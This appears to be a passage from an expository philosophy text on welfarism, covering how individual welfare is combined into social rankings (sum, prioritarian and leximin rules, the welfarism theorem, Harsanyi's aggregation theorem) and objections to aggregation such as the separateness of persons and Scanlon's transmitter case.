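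In two hypothetical outcomes, a woman and a man do the same job and both have a welfare level of 9. In one, their employer pays them equally. In the other, the employer pays the woman less because she is a woman. Nobody ever finds out, and a small inheritance makes up the difference. If these welfare levels are correct, a welfarist must say that the outcomes are equally good. Many people will think the second is worse because the woman has been treated unfairly.

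A list theorist may reply that unfair treatment is bad for the woman even if she never learns of it, so her welfare in the second outcome can't be 9. But we can increase the inheritance until it makes up for this harm too. If discrimination were bad only because it is bad for her, there would then be nothing to object to. Yet even with the larger inheritance, she still seems to have a complaint against her employer, who has given her less than he owed her.

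Ng would say that we object because discrimination usually does a great deal of harm. This may explain why we feel so strongly about it, but it doesn't show that the worker's complaint is mistaken. Her complaint is that the employer paid two people differently for the same work without a good reason, and we can describe that without mentioning harm.

Blackorby and colleagues argue more generally against judging outcomes by anything besides welfare. They change the numbers in the torture case so that both people are slightly better off with the torture, at 71 and 81, than with the transfer of food, at 70 and 80. If we still prefer the transfer, we prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone. This looks like the mistake Keller warns against, and it would be strange to make such a sacrifice for a forest that affects nobody. But the torture has a victim, who may object to it even if it would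 leave him better off overall. If he refused, he could reasonably complain that nobody should torture him for his own good, though much of our objection would disappear if he freely agreed to the torture for the extra unit of welfare.

These complaints are a serious problem for Moore and Crisp's exclusiveness thesis, because the woman and the torture victim seem to have claims against other people that don't depend on their well-being. They are less of a problem for outcome welfarism. If we learned that everyone who worked at a firm that closed a century ago had a good life, we might still hope that the firm paid them fairly, which suggests that unfairness can make an outcome worse even when welfare is the same. But we might have this hope only because we would think less of an employer who cheated his staff. An outcome welfarist can share that opinion of him, and can say that he had a duty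 to pay fairly, as long as she isn't also a consequentialist.

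## How individual welfare is combined into one ranking

Suppose a council accepts outcome welfarism and knows exactly how well off each resident would be under every plan it could adopt. It still can't rank the plans, because welfarism specifies which facts to use but not how to combine them. The council also needs a social welfare function, a rule *W*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) that turns the welfare levels of *n* people into one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

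In this example, three plans affect only the residents Ruth, Sam and Tess. Their welfare profiles, in that order, are (9, 9, 9) under plan A, (4, 16, 16) under plan B and (0, 4, 36) under plan C. For now, we assume that we can compare these numbers between people in any way we like.

### Three rules that disagree

Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare:

*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

The totals are 27, 36 and 40, so C is best. Utilitarians can still care about how money is distributed. As Blackorby and colleagues point out, an extra dollar usually does less for someone who already has plenty, so moving money from rich to poor tends to raise the total. But the numbers here already measure welfare, and the sum gives Tess's thirty-sixth unit the same value as Ruth's first.

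Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. They add up welfare after passing each level through a function *g* that always rises, but ever more slowly:

*W* = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ).

If *g* is the square root, A scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, B scores 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 and C scores 0 + 2 + 6 = 8, so B is best. Moving from B to C would raise Tess from 16 to 36 and lower Ruth from 4 to 0. Tess's gain of 20 and Ruth's loss of 4 each change the score by 2, so they cancel out, and Sam's loss leaves C with a lower score than B.

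Leximin first compares the welfare of the worst-off person in each profile. The lowest levels are 9, 4 and 0, so A is best. If two profiles tie, leximin compares the next worst-off person, so (4, 16, 16) beats (4, 5, 100). Leximin ranks profiles directly, and if welfare can take any real value, no formula that gives each profile a single number can reproduce all of these tie-breaks.

| | A (9, 9, 9) | B (4, 16, 16) | C (0, 4, 36) | Best |
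|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 27 | 36 | 40 | C |
| Sum of square roots | 9 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Minimum | 9 | 4 | 0 | A |

There are many positions in between. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a family of formulas called power means:

*W* = ((*w*₁^*q* + … + *w*ₙ^*q*) / *n*)^(1/*q*).

When *q* is 1, this is the average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group of people just as the sum does. When *q* is ½, it ranks them as the sum of square roots does, and as *q* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. In our example, C is best if *q* is above about 0.85, B is best if *q* is between −0.5 and about 0.85, and A is best if *q* is below −0.5. So two people who both want to give the worse off extra weight may still disagree about the plans if they disagree about how much to give.

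### One ordering for every case

The welfarism theorem requires a welfarist to use the same rule for every comparison if she accepts the three conditions that Blackorby and colleagues use in their defence of welfarism: unlimited domain, Pareto indifference, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The account so far would let her add up welfare when she compares hospitals and use leximin when she compares tax systems, but these conditions together rule that out.

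Let *U*ᵢ(*x*) be person *i*'s welfare in outcome *x*. The theorem says that if the three conditions hold, there is a single ordering *R* of welfare profiles such that, in every case,

*x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if (*U*₁(*x*), …, *U*ₙ(*x*)) *R* (*U*₁(*y*), …, *U*ₙ(*y*)).

The proof generalizes the argument that taking away a free press can't reverse a ranking. Suppose in one town a bridge would produce the profile (4, 16, 16) and a clinic would produce (9, 9, 9), and the bridge is better. In another town, a school would produce (4, 16, 16) and a park would produce (9, 9, 9). To show that the school must be better than the park, we imagine a case that includes all four projects, with every fact about each unchanged. Unlimited domain ensures we can rank all four.

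1. By independence, the bridge is still better than the clinic.
2. By Pareto indifference, the school is exactly as good as the bridge, and the park exactly as good as the clinic.
3. The school is therefore better than the park, because a ranking is transitive.
4. By independence again, the school is also better than the park in its own town.

So if an outcome with profile (4, 16, 16) is better than one with (9, 9, 9) in one case, the same is true in every case, whatever the projects are. (A few more steps cover pairs of outcomes that overlap.) We can then define *R* so that one profile ranks above another if an outcome with the first is better than an outcome with the second. *R* is transitive because, for any three profiles, we can imagine a case with three outcomes that have them.

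The theorem leaves open which ordering *R* is. It could be the sum or leximin, or it could count only Ruth's welfare. Blackorby and colleagues exclude this favouritism with an anonymity condition, which requires the ranking to stay the same if people exchange both their welfare and every other fact about them. This condition alone would allow Ruth's welfare to count for more because she works hard, since anyone who exchanged places with her would take over her hard work too. But together with the other three conditions, it implies that (4, 16, 16) and (16, 4, 16) are equally good, so her welfare can't count for more because of her hard work.

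A non-welfarist has to reject at least one of the three conditions, and usually rejects Pareto indifference. For example, someone rejects it if they think unfair pay makes an outcome worse even when each person is as well off as they would be with fair pay. Rejecting independence is less attractive because the ranking of two outcomes could then change even if every fact about them, including facts unrelated to welfare, stayed the same.

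There are also doubts about unlimited domain. If an outcome is a complete way things could go, it includes everything that anyone feels. A hedonist may then say that the outcome couldn't have had any other welfare profile, so there is no point in asking how good it would be if it did. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) replies that we often don't know an outcome's profile, which gives us a reason to consider several possible profiles, but he admits that it doesn't give us a reason to consider all of them. In *Extensive measurement in social choice* (Nebel 2024), he proves a version of the theorem for more restricted domains.

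Blackorby and colleagues explain why the domain matters. If we consider only one assignment of welfare levels to outcomes, and no two outcomes have the same welfare profile, Pareto indifference never applies. A council could then rank its plans purely by how many trees they saved, and the ranking would still count as welfarist in the formal sense, because some ordering of welfare profiles would match it.

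### Choosing by welfare without a ranking

The welfarism theorem assumes that we can arrange outcomes from best to worst. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, thinks this is too strict, because someone could decide entirely on the basis of welfare and still make choices that no ranking explains. In one of his examples, eight people have these levels of welfare under three options:

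| | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | Persons 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The rule is to choose the option with the smallest total harm, where a person's harm is how much worse off she is than under her best available option. But we ignore a harm if it is less than half as large as another person's harm under a competing option. When all three options are available, person 1 stands to lose 3 units, so we ignore the losses of 1 unit that persons 4 to 8 may suffer. X then has a total harm of 4, Y has 3 and Z has 7, so we choose Y.

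If X becomes unavailable, person 1 will be at 0 whatever we do, so neither Y nor Z harms them. The largest remaining harm is the 2 units that persons 2 and 3 would each lose under Z, so losses of 1 unit now count. The total harm is 5 under Y and 4 under Z, so we choose Z. The rule uses only welfare levels, but no ranking can put Y above Z when X is available and below Z when it isn't.

Nebel therefore characterizes welfarism in terms of choices. He proves that a rule's choices from any set of options depend only on their welfare profiles exactly when it meets three conditions:

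1. If two available options have the same profile, either both are acceptable or neither is.
2. Removing an option that duplicates another's profile never makes an acceptable option unacceptable.
3. Adding such duplicates never makes some of the acceptable options unacceptable while leaving others acceptable.

This result allows the rule to treat the same profiles differently in different cases. If we also assume independence, a suitably unrestricted domain and an unlimited supply of possible options, the same rule must apply in every case, as in the original theorem.

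The change also affects what impartiality requires. Suppose a hundred people could have welfare levels of (100, 1, 2, …, 99) or (1, 2, 3, …, 100). Both profiles contain the same numbers, so the sum, the sum of square roots and leximin all rank them equally. But choosing the second profile leaves person 1 worse off by 99 units and each of the others better off by only 1. Some people think we should prevent one severe harm rather than any number of slight ones, so they will choose the first profile. Nebel points out that they needn't be favouring person 1, since they would do the same for anybody in that position. Impartiality requires only that their choice stay the same if people exchange places in all the options at once.

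This is a good reason not to build a ranking into the definition of welfarism as a view about what to do. But outcome welfarism is a view about which outcomes are better, so it still needs a ranking.

### What we have to compare

If Ruth and Sam each give a number for how well off they are, the two numbers may be on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. How much this matters depends on the rule used to combine the numbers. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished between comparing people's gains in welfare and comparing their levels of welfare. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, when you will probably wonder which of your friends would enjoy it most. You are then comparing gains, so it doesn't matter which friend is better off to begin with. You need to compare levels to find out who is worst off.

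We can see what each rule needs by changing the scales in our example and checking whether the best plan changes:

| Change to the numbers | Sum | Sum of square roots | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | B | A |
| Add 10 to Ruth's | C | B | B |
| Multiply Ruth's by 9 | A | A | B |
| Add 40 to everyone's | C | C | A |
| Replace everyone's with their square roots | B | B | A |

Adding 10 to Ruth's numbers moves the zero point of her scale but can't change the ranking by sum, because it adds 10 to all three totals. Multiplying her numbers by 9 does change the ranking, because her gains and losses then count nine times as much. Ranking by sum therefore requires a common unit, so that a gain of 1 for Ruth is as large as a gain of 1 for Sam, but not a common zero.

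The leximin ranking can change if we rescale only Ruth's welfare numbers, because she may no longer appear to be the worst off. It stays the same if we make the same change to everyone's numbers, as long as higher levels stay higher. Leximin therefore requires comparing levels of welfare between people, but not the sizes of their gains.

Leximin requires less information only if welfare is ordinal, meaning we can tell whether a person is better or worse off but not by how much. Harsanyi shows that if we can compare the sizes of one person's gains, comparing welfare levels between people also lets us compare their gains. Suppose Ruth in one situation is as well off as Sam in another, and they are still equally well off after each receives some benefit. Then their gains must have been equal, and we can measure all their other gains against these.

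The sum of square roots needs levels, units and a meaningful zero. Adding 40 to everyone's welfare leaves every gap between levels unchanged, but it changes the scores to 21, 21.60 and 21.68, which moves C above B. The square root gives much more weight to Ruth at 4 than to Tess at 16, but hardly any more to someone at 44 than to someone at 56. Adding a constant doesn't change the rankings that some other prioritarian formulas produce, but changing the size of the unit can.

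Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* describes an apparently serious problem for prioritarians. Philosophers and economists usually require a rule for combining welfare to give the same ranking for any two sets of numbers that represent the same facts about welfare. The richest scale that Nebel finds at all plausible is a ratio scale, on which we can say that one person is twice as well off as another. Even on this scale, the requirement excludes seemingly reasonable theories that give priority to the worse off when welfare can be negative as well as positive.

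Nebel thinks we can reject the requirement. Doubling all the numbers may mean that everyone is twice as well off, or only that we have halved the unit, and the ranking might reasonably change in the first case but not the second. He therefore defines rules directly on welfare levels, not on the numbers that represent them. One of his rules sets a particular level and ranks outcomes by how many people are above it, using leximin to break ties. This rule doesn't consider how much better off one person is than another. If the level is the one we have been calling 10, no one is above it in A, two people are above it in B, and one person is above it in C, so B is best.

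This shows that a rule can depend on a particular level of welfare without needing a richer welfare scale. A prioritarian can say something similar about where her function bends, but she still has to explain which levels matter and why. Nebel allows that the answer may simply be a basic fact about value, which is unlikely to satisfy someone who doesn't already share the prioritarian's view.

If we allow only comparisons of levels and keep the usual requirement, only two rules are impartial, count any gain as an improvement if nobody loses, and ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. Nebel reports this theorem, which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved. The two rules are leximin and its opposite, leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person and would choose C because of Tess's 36.

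The situation is worse if we can't compare people at all. We then know only that Ruth ranks the plans A, B, C, that Sam ranks them B, A, C, and that Tess ranks them C, B, A. A majority prefers B to each of the others, but majorities don't always produce a ranking. With the profiles (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), two of the three people are better off in the second than in the first, two are better off in the third than in the second, and two are better off in the first than in the third. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. If a rule uses only individual rankings, always produces an overall ranking, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence, it must make one person a dictator.

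Sen's influential response was that Arrow's rules lack the information they need. Welfarists therefore have a strong reason to hope that interpersonal comparisons are possible. Harsanyi thinks they are, because he supposes that the same psychological laws determine everyone's welfare from their resources and personal characteristics, such as their upbringing and tastes. We know these laws only roughly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from ours, but unreliable judgements can still be meaningful. Harsanyi's hardest case is a group of people who say they love an esoteric kind of abstract art that does not move him, and he thinks few moral or political decisions depend on comparisons like that.

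### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if we can make every comparison we want, we still need a reason to add up welfare rather than use another rule. Greaves says in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians gave almost no reason to. Bentham tells his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person, but never explains why they should.

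Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955, and it depends on risk. Many choices lead to a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. How good prospects are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. We can then give outcomes utility numbers for her, so that one prospect is better for her than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
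2. How good prospects are overall satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows the outcome).

The conclusion is that we can rank outcomes by a weighted sum of these utilities:

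*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, where every *a*ᵢ is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to show how this works. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we give each of them a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as an 80 per cent chance of a banana and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut, so her utility for an apple is 0.8. Bob's utility for a strawberry, found the same way, is 0.6. On the overall scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts are worth 0. Let *a* be the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *b* the overall value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. We want to find *x*, the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

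Two prospects each depend on the toss of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both prospects give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so they are equally good overall by the ex-ante Pareto principle.

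The first prospect has an expected value of ½*x*. In the second, Ann's apple alone is worth 0.8*a*, because it is as good for her as an 80 per cent chance of a banana and makes no difference to Bob. Bob's strawberry alone is worth 0.6*b*. So

½*x* = ½(0.8*a*) + ½(0.6*b*), and therefore *x* = 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*.

The value of benefiting both people is the value of benefiting Ann plus the value of benefiting Bob. These values add because expected utility theory adds up value across possibilities, and the ex-ante Pareto principle lets us replace benefits that people receive in the same possibility with benefits that they receive in separate ones. Someone who values equality may object to that replacement, since Ann and Bob can both do well only if they benefit in the same possibility.

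### Equal weights

Harsanyi's premises don't determine how large *a* and *b* are. They could each be ½, or *a* could be ¾ and *b* ¼. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that we can always hide the weights by choosing different units for the two people's scales, so that the formula looks like an ordinary sum. But rescaling in this way doesn't show that equal gains in welfare count equally.

The weights can change the result. If utility equals welfare in the council's example and Ruth's utility counts three times as much as anyone else's, the totals are 45 for A, 44 for B and 40 for C. The council should then choose A, which the unweighted sum ranks last.

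To get equal weights, Harsanyi needs a way to compare Ruth's gains with Sam's and a premise of impartiality, such as anonymity. Greaves accepts this criticism. Neither addition seems very demanding, because few people who are willing to add up welfare would want to give some people's welfare more weight. But the comparison has to come from outside the theorem, which starts from a separate ranking of prospects for each person.

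### Whether Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a deeper objection. Harsanyi's utilities, known as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, correctly describe how good risky prospects are for a person, but this leaves open whether they measure how much welfare she gets from an outcome.

Suppose that, for each of our three residents, a guaranteed welfare level of 9 is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 36. The gamble averages 18, but its risk makes it much worse than a guaranteed 18. A utility equal to the square root of welfare fits this case, since √9 = 3 is halfway between √0 = 0 and √36 = 6. If the same formula fits all their other prospects and we give everyone equal weight, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the council should add up the square roots of the residents' welfare levels. B is then best, as the prioritarian said, although C has the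 most welfare.

Harsanyi's premises alone don't distinguish a utilitarian from a prioritarian. Sen objected in 1977 that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas utilitarianism needs cardinal utility, which also measures the sizes of gains. The theory starts with a ranking of prospects, and we choose numbers that make the formula for prospects simple. We could represent the same facts by replacing each utility *u* with 2^*u*, but we would then multiply people's numbers instead of adding them.

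Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer the objection without assuming that utility numbers and welfare numbers are the same. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no views about risk, and suppose that she can extend her ranking to risky prospects in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. She must rank the welfare profiles (9, 9, 9) and (1, 1, 25) as equally good, because each adds up to 27. But if people's utilities were the square roots of their welfare, and everyone had equal weight, Harsanyi's theorem would give these profiles scores of 9 and 7.

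More generally, her overall utility has to be a function of total welfare, and by Harsanyi's theorem it also has to be a sum of separate functions of each person's welfare:

*f*(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) = *f*₁(*w*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*w*ₙ).

Under mild conditions, only straight lines with the same slope satisfy this equation, so people's utilities must rise linearly with their welfare. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

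This shows that if a utilitarian can accept Harsanyi's premises, those premises support something close to utilitarianism. But a prioritarian can deny that a utilitarian can accept them. In our square-root case, a utilitarian about outcomes without risk would have to give up either expected utility theory or the ex-ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are answering Sen's criticism, not establishing utilitarianism.

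Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen has identified a real disagreement. Sen assumes that there is already a fact about how much larger one gain in welfare is than another. On the council's original scale, the gain from 9 to 36 is three times the gain from 0 to 9. On the square-root scale, the two gains are equal. Greaves suggests that before modern decision theory emerged in the 1940s, words such as "welfare" and "happiness" didn't determine which of these scales people meant. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose the scale that fits risky prospects and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. The numbers 9, 10 and 8 would then be totals of welfare, and a council that chose B would be utilitarian after all.

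This is plausible for benefits as different as a friendship and a successful career, where we can hardly say that one is exactly three times as good as the other. It is less plausible for a hedonist like Bentham, who measured pleasure partly by its duration. If two hours of an unchanging pleasure contain twice as much pleasure as one, he can compare at least some gains without mentioning risk. It is then a substantive question whether two hours for certain are exactly as good for someone as an even chance of four hours or none.

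## Objections to trading one person's welfare against another's

The council should choose plan C, with the profile (0, 4, 36), over plan A, with (9, 9, 9), if it goes by total welfare. C leaves Tess 27 units better off and Ruth and Sam only 14 units worse off between them. But Ruth gets none of Tess's gain, so someone who agrees with Harsanyi about how to measure welfare may still doubt that it can make up for Ruth's loss.

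### The separateness of persons

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from the online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of going to the dentist. Utilitarians reason the same way about gains and losses to different people, which Rawls thought was a mistake. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in University of Notre Dame teaching material on justice). Nozick similarly complained that using someone for another's benefit does not take enough account of "the fact that he is a separate person" (quoted in the blog post *Sacrifice and separate persons*, 2005).

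We can put the objection like this:

1. A larger gain justifies a loss only if it compensates the person who bears the loss.
2. A gain compensates someone only if she receives it herself.
3. When we rank outcomes by total welfare, we let gains to some people justify losses to others who receive nothing.
4. So we should not rank outcomes by total welfare.

Suppose a visit to the dentist lowers Tess's welfare by 2 units today and spares her a loss of 5 next year. She ends up 3 units better off. If Ruth could suffer the loss of 2 units in her place, the total would still rise by 3, but nobody would be 3 units better off, because Tess would be 5 units better off and Ruth 2 units worse off.

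The English philosopher R. M. Hare replied that having equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to their interests, "which is exactly what utilitarianism requires". This explains how someone can favour the greatest total welfare without imagining society as one person. But equal concern doesn't clearly lead to adding up people's welfare. A mother who cares equally about her two children may help the one who is struggling, even if the other would gain slightly more.

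In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell answers the related charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for welfare. On his "token-pluralistic" utilitarianism, each person's welfare matters separately, so a gain to Tess can outweigh Ruth's loss without cancelling it. Hurka explained in much the same way why we regret the pleasure that Ann misses. The post *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that it is the opponents of aggregation who fail to value people independently. If we value people in this way, each further person harmed should matter to us as a further loss. These are good answers to the charge about containers, but they don't compensate Ruth for her loss.

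Ruth's argument is weakest in its first premise. If the council moved from C to A, Tess would lose 27 units and get nothing back, so the premise forbids that move too. The premise therefore counts against leximin and prioritarianism as much as against the sum. The dissertation *The Separateness of Persons* similarly concludes that the separateness of persons is too weak an idea either to undermine utilitarianism or to support moral rights. Rawls and Nozick both started from this idea and arrived at very different theories. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces that difference to their different ideas of what is morally important about being a person.

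Ruth needs to say more about what is wrong with plan C. She might say, in the spirit of Rawls, that 0 is too low a level to leave anyone at for the sake of someone already well off. This is an objection to adding up welfare, and the council can answer it by using a formula that depends on how welfare is distributed. Such a formula also answers part of Sen and Williams's complaint that utilitarianism treats people like petrol tanks in a study of a country's petrol consumption.

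Or Ruth might say, like Nozick, that the council has no right to use her. Suppose she ends up at 0 because the council seizes her house to make a garden for Tess. In another town, the council lets a flood destroy someone's house because it could save the house only by letting the water ruin a neighbour's garden. The welfare profiles are the same in both towns, but Nozick would object only to the seizure. No social welfare function can reflect that difference, so this objection is to welfarism itself. As with Lewd's right to read, an outcome welfarist can still treat Ruth's right to her house as a limit on what others may do.

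### The pleasure-wizard

Sen's pleasure-wizard raises a problem about adding even if nobody has any prior right to what we are distributing. A is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as B, the pleasure-wizard. To put numbers on this, suppose that A gets √*x* units of welfare from an income of *x*, that B gets 2√*x*, and that they have 100 units of income to share. If A receives *x*, total welfare is

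√*x* + 2√(100 − *x*).

This is largest when a little more income would do as much for A as for B:

1 / (2√*x*) = 1 / √(100 − *x*), so 100 − *x* = 4*x*, and *x* = 20.

A utilitarian would therefore give A 20 units of income and B 80. As Sen says, A is doubly worse off, since he gets less out of the same income and then also gets less income. Other rules divide the money differently:

| Rule | A's income | B's income | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total welfare |
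|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Sum of square roots | 38.6 | 61.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 21.9 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Leximin | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Priority for the worse off helps A, but perhaps less than one would expect. A prioritarian rule that uses square roots still gives B more money, because his greater efficiency outweighs the extra weight on A's gains. One that uses logarithms gives them equal incomes. A gets more than half only if the function is more concave than a logarithm.

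Sen's argument requires only that being badly off gives A some claim to extra money, apart from how much he would gain from it. Sen doesn't think this claim must always win. He also doesn't claim that disabled people always gain less from extra money. A man who needs a wheelchair might gain far more from the money than anyone else would, and then utilitarians would give it to him.

Harsanyi called it unfair discrimination to give different weights to two people's "equally urgent human needs". But a prioritarian doesn't favour A because of who he is, since she would give B's gains the same extra weight if B were equally badly off. Harsanyi also assumes that the two needs are equally urgent, which Sen disputes. A better utilitarian reply is that officials can seldom tell who the pleasure-wizards are. If everyone turns the same income into the same welfare, with diminishing returns, the sum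 of welfare is largest when incomes are equal. That is a sensible reason to divide money equally in practice, but Sen calls the result "egalitarianism by serendipity" because it depends on people being alike.

Leximin also has trouble with people who, in Sen's example, need champagne and caviar to reach a level of utility that others get from a sandwich and beer. If A is one of them, his formula may still be √*x*, and leximin again gives him 80 of the 100 units. Many of us would want to give the extra money to the disabled man but not to the champagne drinker. Rawls's reason was that people are responsible for their own ends. The welfare numbers are the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to treat the two men differently needs to know why their welfare is low. This objection therefore applies to every rule that uses only levels of welfare, unlike the pleasure-wizard objection, which applies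 only to adding.

### One large loss against many small ones

Some philosophers doubt that the number of people affected should count at all. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one stranger or five others is not obliged to save the five, because each person would lose one life and nobody would suffer the loss of five. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of survival.

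We can answer Taurek without adding up different people's welfare. Suppose each person will have a lifetime welfare of 64 if saved and 16 if not. Saving the one gives (64, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16). From an impartial view, this is as good as saving just one of the five, which would give (16, 64, 16, 16, 16, 16). Saving all five gives (16, 64, 64, 64, 64, 64), which is better for four people and worse for no one. So saving the five is better than saving the one, and even leximin ranks it higher. Scanlon, who is not a utilitarian, also thinks that a principle that doesn't require us to save the larger group fails to give each person's claim the same moral force. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, tries to show how the numbers can matter even if we have to justify our choice to each person separately.

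Counting the people affected is much harder to defend when the harms are unequal. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. We can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, which has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

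No additive rule can agree with Scanlon for every number of viewers. Take a death that lowers someone's lifetime welfare from 64 to 16 and headaches that each lower someone's from 64 to 63.99. By total welfare, the death costs 48 and each headache 0.01, so any number of headaches above 4,800 is worse than the death. With square roots, the death costs 8 − 4 = 4 and each headache about 0.000625, so it takes about 6,400. In general, if a rule adds up *g*(*w*) for each person, enough headaches outweigh the death as soon as

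*N* × [*g*(64) − *g*(63.99)] > *g*(64) − *g*(16).

Both brackets are positive and finite, so some number *N* will always be large enough. Changing *g* changes only how large *N* must be.

The utilitarian Alastair Norcross accepts this. According to *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation*, he even thinks it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent "some finite number of headaches". Utilitarians can point out that we are bad at imagining large numbers, and they can also argue from risk. Suppose 10,000 people are each about to have one of these headaches. We can prevent them all, but one of these people will then die young, and nobody can tell beforehand who. Each person's expected loss from that risk is 48 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0048, which is less than the 0.01 they would lose from a headache. If we judge each person's prospects by expected welfare, preventing the headaches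 is better for everyone beforehand, so it is better overall by the ex-ante Pareto principle. Most of us run small risks of this kind, for example by driving to the shops for something we could do without.

This is a serious argument, but it won't persuade everyone who wants to free Jones. They can reject the ex-ante Pareto principle because somebody is certain to die, and having had good odds will be little comfort to that person. If they do, they still need a rule that protects people like Jones.

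Leximin protects the person who would otherwise die, because she would be the worst off. But as Sen points out, it ranks outcomes without regard to how many people gain or lose, or by how much. It ranks (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1). If we could raise either one person's welfare from 5 to 5.001 or a million people's from 6 to 100, leximin would rank the gain of 0.001 higher, which is at least as hard to believe as the conclusion about headaches.

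Sen considers a milder rule on which a worse-off person has priority over exactly one better-off person, but not necessarily over several. He reports a proof that, under ordinary conditions, this rule implies leximin. Suppose, for example, that three people have welfare levels (1, 10, 10). If we raise the worst-off person to 1.5 and lower one of the others to 3, only two people are affected, so (1.5, 3, 10) is better under the milder rule. If we then raise the worst-off person to 2 and lower the remaining person to 3, (2, 3, 3) is better again. So (2, 3, 3) is better than (1, 10, 10), although two people each lose 7 so that one can gain 1. The same argument works with a million better-off people if we divide the gain into a million parts.

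Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show that this is not a peculiarity of Sen's rule. Someone who never lets tiny gains to the well-off justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off must, given a few standard conditions, give the worst-off absolute priority. Sakamoto proves a similar result with fewer conditions. The idea of his proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose we accept two principles:

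1. **Priority:** A gain of 10 to a poor person outweighs a loss of 0.1 to each of any number of rich people.
2. **Aggregation:** A gain of 5 to each of 100 people outweighs a loss of 1 to one person.

There are 60 poor people at welfare level 20 and 66,000 rich people at 100. We apply Priority once for each poor person, which raises the poor to 30 and lowers the rich to 94. We then apply Aggregation eleven times to each poor person, benefiting a different hundred rich people each time. This lowers the poor to 19 and raises the rich to 99. Everyone ends up 1 unit worse off, even though the two principles count every step as an improvement. Utilitarians and standard prioritarians can avoid this result by rejecting Priority, and defenders of leximin can avoid it by rejecting Aggregation.

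Some rankings avoid the problem by making the size of the population matter. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe one that multiplies the best-off person's level by 1, the next person's by 2, the next by 4, and so on. It gives (5, 5) a score of 15 and (3, 10) a score of 16, so it ranks the unequal profile higher. But if we add an exact copy of each person, (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 and (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66, so the equal profile ranks higher. It is hard to see why doubling the population in this way should reverse the ranking. Sakamoto's own solution requires accepting small losses for the sake of large gains only when a large enough share of the population gains. Whether a million people's gains outweigh one person's small loss may then depend on how many unaffected people there are.

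### Counting only relevant claims

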